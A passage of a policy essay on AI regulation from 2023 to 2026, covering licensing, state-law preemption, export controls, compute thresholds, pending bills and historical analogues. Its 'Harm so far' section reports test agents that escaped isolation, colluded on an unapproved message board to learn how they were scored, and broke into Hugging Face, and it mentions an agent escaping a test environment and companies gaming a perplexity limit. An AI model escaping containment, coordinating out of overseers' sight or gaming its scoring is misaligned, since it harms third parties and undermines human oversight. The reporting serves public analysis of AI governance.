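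Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, made the charge of regulatory capture the same week. Its *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* warned that compliance costs would keep competitors out and help China catch up. The paperwork alone would probably not have had either effect. Altman said GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had cost more than $100 million to train, so a fixed compliance cost of $2 million would have added less than 2% to that.

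Delay could have mattered much more. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year, or about fifteenfold over an eighteen-month review. A newcomer's model could be out of date by the time the agency approved it, while OpenAI kept selling models that were already licensed.

Two years later, with the other party in power, Altman opposed the idea, telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave joined him in asking for a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong reports in *Transcript* (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, described the change as a pivot to "opposing all meaningful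 regulation". The change is hard to reconcile with a steady plan to use regulation to keep out competitors, because OpenAI had more rivals in 2025 than in 2023 and so more to gain from such a barrier. Altman may have changed his mind or told each Congress what it wanted to hear.

### The fight over state laws

States began writing their own AI laws when no federal law seemed likely soon. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent, though that act had restricted only taxes. The Senate version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

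California passed a law that September requiring developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York passed a similar law in December.

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states concerned. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order's effect depended on court rulings and on how much states wanted the money.

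In June 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, drafted a law that would have set federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This was a better bargain than the 2025 ban, which offered no federal rule in return. The companies' complaint about a patchwork of rules is also valid, and it predates the debate over AI. Pacific Bell made it in San Francisco in 1990 about rules for computer screens.

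### Approval without a licensing law

The federal government got a form of AI licensing in 2026 without passing a law. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

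The Commerce Department imposed a blunter restriction on 12 June, telling Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the trigger was apparently the models' ability to find security flaws. Anthropic had said that a preview model had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July.

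The encryption controls of the 1990s also hurt Americans, by weakening the products they could buy. In 2026, Americans lost access to the product entirely, but only for 19 days.

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, studied what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which promise great economic value and also affect national security. Her American cases were aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. As each matured, the government tried to stop companies and researchers from passing knowledge and products to adversaries. She predicted that the state would exert more control over AI through tools such as export controls, that AI firms would face more legislation and more pressure to serve national defence, and that researchers would lose influence. The June directive, almost seven years later, fits her prediction about exports.

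### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills under consideration in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a shift that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable.

| Bill | What it would require of frontier developers | Who would test the models |
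|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a model is released | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Federal safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, liability for unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside the companies |

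The FRONTIER Act succeeded the June draft. The version introduced in July set heavier duties for larger developers, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally signed on to Trahan's revised bill. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one, far short of a majority.

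The MONITOR Act comes closest to the prior approval that failed in Sweden. Sweden's inspectors had to deal with thousands of harmless files, but a few companies release only a few dozen frontier models a year, so officials could read every application. The Defense Department's Orange Book is a more worrying precedent because its ratings often came too late to be useful.

Slowness is also the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Without waiting for Congress, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

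### Counting operations

Any rule for frontier models has to define them, usually by the number of computing operations used in training. President Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10^26, and California's law uses the same figure. If a chip completes 10^15 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties to test it and report incidents.

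The old export limits were based on how fast a computer could work, whereas these thresholds are based on how much computation went into training a model. Regulators use both as substitutes for something they can't easily measure, and both have become less accurate. As ordinary chips got faster, the export limits covered more and more harmless machines. The training threshold is missing models it was meant to cover.

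Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. Another of the company's founders said that many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the company's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter replying to that post points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, such as Fable, may have used more.

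This fits the sixfold estimate, by which an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have taken about 5 × 10^23 three years later. Under California law, a company whose best model used 5 × 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier developer, however capable the model was.

Lowering the compute threshold would help only briefly, and it would bring in older kinds of model that nobody is worried about. Legislators have begun to add other tests. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, California's law also considers revenue, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act tied duties to the developer's size. Size is a cruder guide to danger than compute, but better algorithms don't reduce a company's revenue the way they reduce the compute needed to train a model.

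The figure also matters for treaties. Some proposals for international agreements would monitor large data centres and leave smaller ones alone, assuming that nobody could train a dangerous model in a small one. backslashN thinks Anthropic's statement is very bad news for such plans, and the arithmetic supports this.

### Where AI differs from personal computers and the internet

The rules that worked best for the early internet applied to the network's owner and not to newcomers. Whether legislators can do the same for AI depends partly on what it takes to enter the market.

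A dial-up provider could run on rented telephone lines, but a developer of frontier models needs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models is growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems. Kaplan's figure suggests that the final training run may be cheaper than people assume. At $2 an hour for the chip described above, 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million, which is still far beyond a hobbyist's means. That leaves out failed experiments, staff, data and the cost of serving customers, which may well be larger.

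Building a product on a rented AI model is still cheap. A start-up that does this is in much the same position as an internet provider in 1995, and requiring a licence for every such product would repeat Sweden's mistake. The company that rents out the model is closer to AT&T, because its customers depend on its prices and terms.

The incumbents in AI were also bigger at the start. IBM left personal computers to newcomers for six years. Google was already one of the world's largest companies when the AI boom began, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by early 2023. OpenAI was founded only in 2015, so newcomers can still reach the top, but they have needed a large company's money and computers. None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, deals with access to computing power. The bills address danger, and passing one would not resolve the question of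 competition.

### Copying and recalling a model

How easily people can copy a model depends on how the developer releases it. Most leading American companies keep their models on their own computers and let customers send requests. Anthropic could therefore withdraw two models everywhere at short notice, which Philip Zimmermann could never have done with PGP. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can keep and run the model.

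Open models lag behind closed ones, but not by much. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American government testers reported on its hacking ability on 23 July, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. On a test of 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open model. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished in six or seven.

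The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An American export rule can't restrict a model like this, just as the encryption rules couldn't restrict foreign software.

The case for delay is much stronger for publishing weights than for offering a service, because nobody can undo publication. The British and American testers learned a good deal in a week, four days before the deadline for the weights. Collingridge's objection, that nobody knows enough in time, has less force when a laboratory can measure an ability before release. But testers can't measure how many people will use the ability to do harm.

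Gradual release of a closed model resembles the limited trial, where a few users reveal the problems for everyone else. Altman (2023) defended OpenAI's practice this way in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. The company had tested GPT-4 for more than six months but couldn't foresee every abuse, so it released models to growing groups of people and watched what happened, an approach that works for harms that start small.

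### Harm so far

Much of the alarm about computers in 1970 concerned things nobody had yet done, whereas some of what people have warned about with AI has already happened. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the model invented results, so the hackers had to check its output by hand. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the attacks they reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

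In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its best models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that the models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models did what their instructions called for, and that the people who removed the safeguards and built the test environment were at fault.

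They are right about who was responsible, but their account of the models is too simple. The independent evaluator METR investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, which nobody had asked them to do.

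The closest precedent is the 1988 worm, another experiment that got out of its author's control. It led to no new legal duty for software companies. The response has been quicker this time. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

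None of this shows that the gravest warnings are right. Some researchers fear that people will permanently lose control of AI, or that AI will help someone cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. Neither has happened. The July incident is evidence that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its agents. That is one step in the first scenario, and the later steps are still debated.

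### What the leading companies want now

Altman changed position again in November 2026. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), commenting on the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, writes that this amounts to "saying there are no limits".

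OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and lower is better. OpenAI has admitted several problems with perplexity, including that companies' scores are hard to compare. The most serious is that it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which scored about the same on prediction but 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

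A limit on perplexity would have treated those two models alike. As Kaplan argues, it would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would do some good but other ways of slowing down would do more. They add that companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so pass as a weaker model.

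The proposal may be self-serving, but in a different way than the 2023 licence might have been. A limit on the most capable models binds the leading companies and lets the others catch up. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its best models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. But after that incident, and a break-in two months before, OpenAI also needs to win back trust, and a promise with no number and no inspector is an easy way to try. *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of the proposal, credits competition with preventing a concentration of power but doesn't explain how rivals would agree on limits without weakening that competition.

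Anthropic's criticisms also serve its own interests. The curve Kaplan published includes three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the newest, from November, predicts text much better than its predecessors. A limit on perplexity would therefore constrain Anthropic early. The company has offered more on verification. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that Anthropic publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

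Both firms are probably sincere about the danger and aware of their interests, and a legislator doesn't have to decide which motive drives them. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission judged self-regulation of privacy by checking what websites did. Evaluators who can publish their findings could check AI companies in the same way.

### Choosing the comparison

These arguments depend largely on which historical cases they use. Sinofsky picked technologies that flourished. Leung picked ones that the American government considered strategic, so its attempts to control them are unsurprising. The European project on early warnings mostly picked hazards that people had ignored.

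Survivorship bias makes this worse, because people remember the technologies that succeeded. Suppose governments regulated 20 inventions and left another 20 alone, and 10 in each group prospered. Regulation would have made no difference, but somebody who lists only the famous unregulated inventions will find 10 successes out of 10. Disasters that a rule prevented are also missing from the record. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built or acquired them, either because the fear was exaggerated or because the treaties worked.

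Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for Rand, tried to avoid picking a favourite by comparing four technologies that people had already proposed as models for AI. Altman, for example, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vermeer's table has no column for AI, but the evidence of 2026 suggests the last one here:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI in 2026 |
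|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | Yes, but lower for those who follow |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips and data centres, for training |

The "No" for the internet is overstated. Vermeer argues that its risks to safety and national security were largely unforeseen at the start, but Willis Ware had raised the possibility of foreign spying by 1967. No single precedent in the table fits all of AI. Training frontier models most resembles nuclear technology, because it needs scarce equipment that inspectors can count. Once a model's weights are public, it resembles encryption, and Vermeer warns against any policy that depends on controlling the spread of software.

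Aviation, which is outside Vermeer's comparison, shows that safety rules need not limit competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out, while a separate agency certified aircraft and pilots. Congress began phasing out the board's controls in 1978 but kept certification. New airlines entered, and flying kept getting safer. But aviation regulators learn from crashes, which is a poor method for AI if the first bad accident could be catastrophic.

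Medicines offer the clearest evidence that prior approval can save lives. Around 1960 an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, without better proof that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. But Sam Peltzman estimated that the stricter law that followed in 1962 cut the number of new drugs by more than half. A drug is also easier to test than an AI model because it has a fixed composition and a stated purpose.

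People who warn against excessive caution usually cite nuclear power. American regulators issued no permits to build new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and power companies burned coal and gas, which also caused harm. Regulation was only one cause of the gap, since power companies had already stopped ordering reactors as costs rose and growth in demand slowed.

All three systems focus on what happens when a product goes on sale or into service, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test. Biologists also faced the risk of harm during research in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. They voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and resumed under containment rules. Vermeer attributes their success to a small community that agreed on the risks.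 AI researchers had no such agreement in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause and even many of its signers kept working. Vermeer thought that a frightening enough incident might change that.
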